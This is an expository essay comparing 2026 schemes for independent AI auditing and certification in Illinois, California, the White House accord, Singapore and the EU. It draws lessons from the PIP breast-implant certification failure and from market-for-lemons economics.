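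| Illinois SB 315 | A large frontier developer | The law and the developer's own safety framework | An independent auditor chosen by the developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Yearly audits from 2028, with fines |
| White House accord | A developer's internal controls | Not defined in detail | Outside auditors or evaluators | Not defined in detail | Voluntary |
| Singapore's programme | A testing firm | Best practices in technical testing | The AI Verify Foundation | The firm's technical ability | Recognition of the firm, not of any AI product |

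### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 became law in the summer of 2026. It applies to companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company it covers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company deals with *catastrophic risks*, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. From 2028, an independent auditor must report each year on whether the company has substantially complied with these duties. The auditor must also assess the company's internal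 controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor therefore mainly checks compliance with the developer's own plan. Suppose the framework allows a company to release a model if five expert teams fail to break its safeguards in 40 hours. The auditor would confirm that five teams tried and failed, but wouldn't have to judge whether the model is safe enough to release, even though a sixth team might well succeed.

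The audit still has some substance. The framework must cover risks from internal use and explain how outsiders assess catastrophic risks. Anyone can read the framework and criticise a weak limit, and the company must publish its reasons for every material change. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks compliance with this ban, so an auditor who found that a company had concealed a serious danger would have to report it.

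The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the company can require that they stay on its premises and can limit note-taking. The public sees a summary and a redacted report. Even the state's Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted version. The company must describe and justify what it removes, but readers can't easily judge the justification without seeing the missing text.

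Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company the law covers, so the threat of a critical report may matter more than the fine.

### Voluntary verification and registered auditors in California

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates *independent verification organisations*, auditors whom the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish the criteria for these organisations.

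These organisations could judge the safety of a system, but nobody has to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary. An earlier version of the bill included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" in its definition of a covered audit, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 813*. In the signed law, a covered audit examines only the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

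If a system causes harm and the victim sues, an audit under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can use a good audit to show that it took care, and the victim can point to a warning in the report that the developer ignored. This compromise is sensible because complete protection from lawsuits would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

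AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer a covered audit in California without joining a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), each audit report must describe the scope, the results, any important gaps in the evidence or access, and whether the company followed its internal safety rules, as far as they fall within the scope. The law doesn't require auditors to decide whether those rules are good enough, or require any company to undergo an audit.

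### The White House accord and Singapore's testers

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord with President Trump. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings. NDTV Profit's September 2026 report, *'Robust Internal Control'*, describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

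Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could invite a critical team for a year while another pays a former adviser to examine two easy questions, and both could claim to have kept the promise. Avani Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is correct. Under the accord, outsiders are to judge controls, but it contains no measure of how safe the resulting system should be.

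Singapore is starting by certifying the firms that test AI systems. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of a government agency, planned to launch its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in the third quarter of 2026. The foundation will assess whether firms have the technical skill to do this testing. It can build on a trial scheme that had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors since February 2025.

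A hospital could use the list to find a competent tester for its X-ray software. But the accreditation doesn't show that any particular test was thorough, or that a product passed one.

### Who checks the certifiers

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered *accreditation* but decided that the AI market was not yet ready for it. Accreditation is official confirmation that an assessor is competent and impartial. The government counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market but said the quality of their services was unclear. Certificates of AI assurance skills existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service.

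The government chose to begin with a code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need. It worried that certifying methods too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Singapore's programme avoids part of this problem because it covers only technical testing, which is easier to define than the whole field.

In the EU, national authorities designate notified bodies, and the 2026 amendments make this quicker for bodies that already assess products. These bodies can submit one application covering both products and AI systems, and reuse existing documents. This should prevent a shortage of assessors, but a body with long experience of X-ray machines may not know how to find leaks between training and test data. Authorities would have to test for that skill separately.

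California's registration is much weaker than accreditation. Auditors supply a description of their services and methods, and the agency publishes it. The law requires auditors to be competent, but the agency doesn't have to examine them before registering them. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem.

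The rules on conflicts of interest also differ:

- **EU:** A notified body may not help to design or market high-risk systems, or offer advice that could affect its independence. A company that both advises and certifies its clients, as TRUSTIFAI does, would have difficulty meeting this rule.
- **Illinois:** The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
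- **California AB 1405:** Auditors may not evaluate their own work or have any relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This would more clearly cover a business partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

All three let the developer choose and pay the assessor. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bans them from seeking or negotiating one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for such a job still has a reason to be lenient.

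An assessor will also take more care if a bad assessment can cost it money. Notified bodies in the EU must normally have liability insurance, but whether victims can claim damages from them depends on national law. Under the Illinois law, the fines apply to developers, and private citizens can't sue over violations. In California, an auditor can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General.

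### The implants that passed inspection

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV AUSTRIA, assessed PIP's quality management as a notified body. In a 2017 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland's inspectors had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. They never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined.

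In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been using industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. The company had hidden this from the inspectors, who had assessed procedures that did not match the product it sold. A French court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

Comparing silicone purchases with implant sales might have revealed the fraud. Suppose a company sells 100,000 implants a year and each contains 300 grams of silicone, so it needs 30 tonnes a year. If its invoices show that it bought only 3 tonnes of the approved silicone, an inspector knows that something is wrong without testing any implants.

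The Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But inspectors who announce every visit and examine only what they are shown are unlikely to find such evidence. National law determined whether a certifier had to compensate patients, and German and French courts have reached different conclusions about TÜV Rheinland.

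The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, including for the X-ray software. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones. This omission matters for biometric systems that no such product law covers. A certifier could check these systems by sending test images to the live service without warning, or by comparing the running model's hash with the approved model's. An audit like the one in Illinois could fail in the same way as PIP's inspections if the auditor looked only at documents the company had prepared.

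### Would certificates reward better products?

Companies might accept stricter checks if safer products sold better. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that safer products don't sell better now because buyers can't tell careful developers from careless ones. They compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which bad used cars drive out good ones.

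Suppose a carefully made product costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a carelessly made one costs $20 and is worth $40. If half of the products are carefully made and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $70. The careful company loses at least $10 on every sale and leaves the market. Now suppose an independent certificate costs $5 per product and only carefully made products can get it. The careful company can then charge $100 and earn $15 on each product.

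Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues. A company that describes its product's weaknesses helps its competitors and gives lawyers material for a lawsuit, while a company that stays silent avoids both. Investors can't easily judge the risks either. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to be more successful, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

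Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover *outcomes*, the effects a system has on people when it is in use. A certifier of the X-ray software would then check both how many cases the software missed and whether patients got the right treatment sooner. This could reveal problems that testing the software alone would not, such as doctors trusting it too much.

The argument depends on certifiers rejecting careless products. If a third of the careless products in the example also got the certificate, a certified product would be worth $85 to a buyer on average. The careful company would only just cover its costs, and with a more lenient certifier it would lose money again. Lenient certification is a realistic danger, because vendors could choose lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria. A public authority that assigned certifiers and published their error rates would reduce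 this danger.

Outcomes also take time to measure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to give buyers a reliable signal before harm accumulates, but a new product has no outcomes yet. A certifier could first approve the X-ray software for a few hospitals, then extend the certificate if the results are good. This doesn't work for catastrophic risks, because nobody should wait for a model to help build a biological weapon before judging its safeguards.

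### Can outside assessment make things worse?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, supports the aim of outside assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poor system could overlook the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

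The Illinois law has a similar limitation, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes most everyday harms. A developer could pass every audit while its model treated thousands of job applicants unfairly. Supporters can reasonably reply that a law doesn't have to cover every danger to be useful, and that other laws deal with discrimination, as long as nobody presents the audit as proof that the model is safe in general. California's rule that auditors must report the limits of their work would help, but only if buyers read the report.

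The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to design evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Developers' own tests have the same problem, so this isn't a reason to leave testing to them. But a mistaken outside certificate can do more damage, because people are more likely to rely on it. Until the tests improve, legislators could require narrow certificates with an expiry date, such as one stating that a named version of the X-ray software missed no more than 1% of pneumonia cases in twenty named hospitals.
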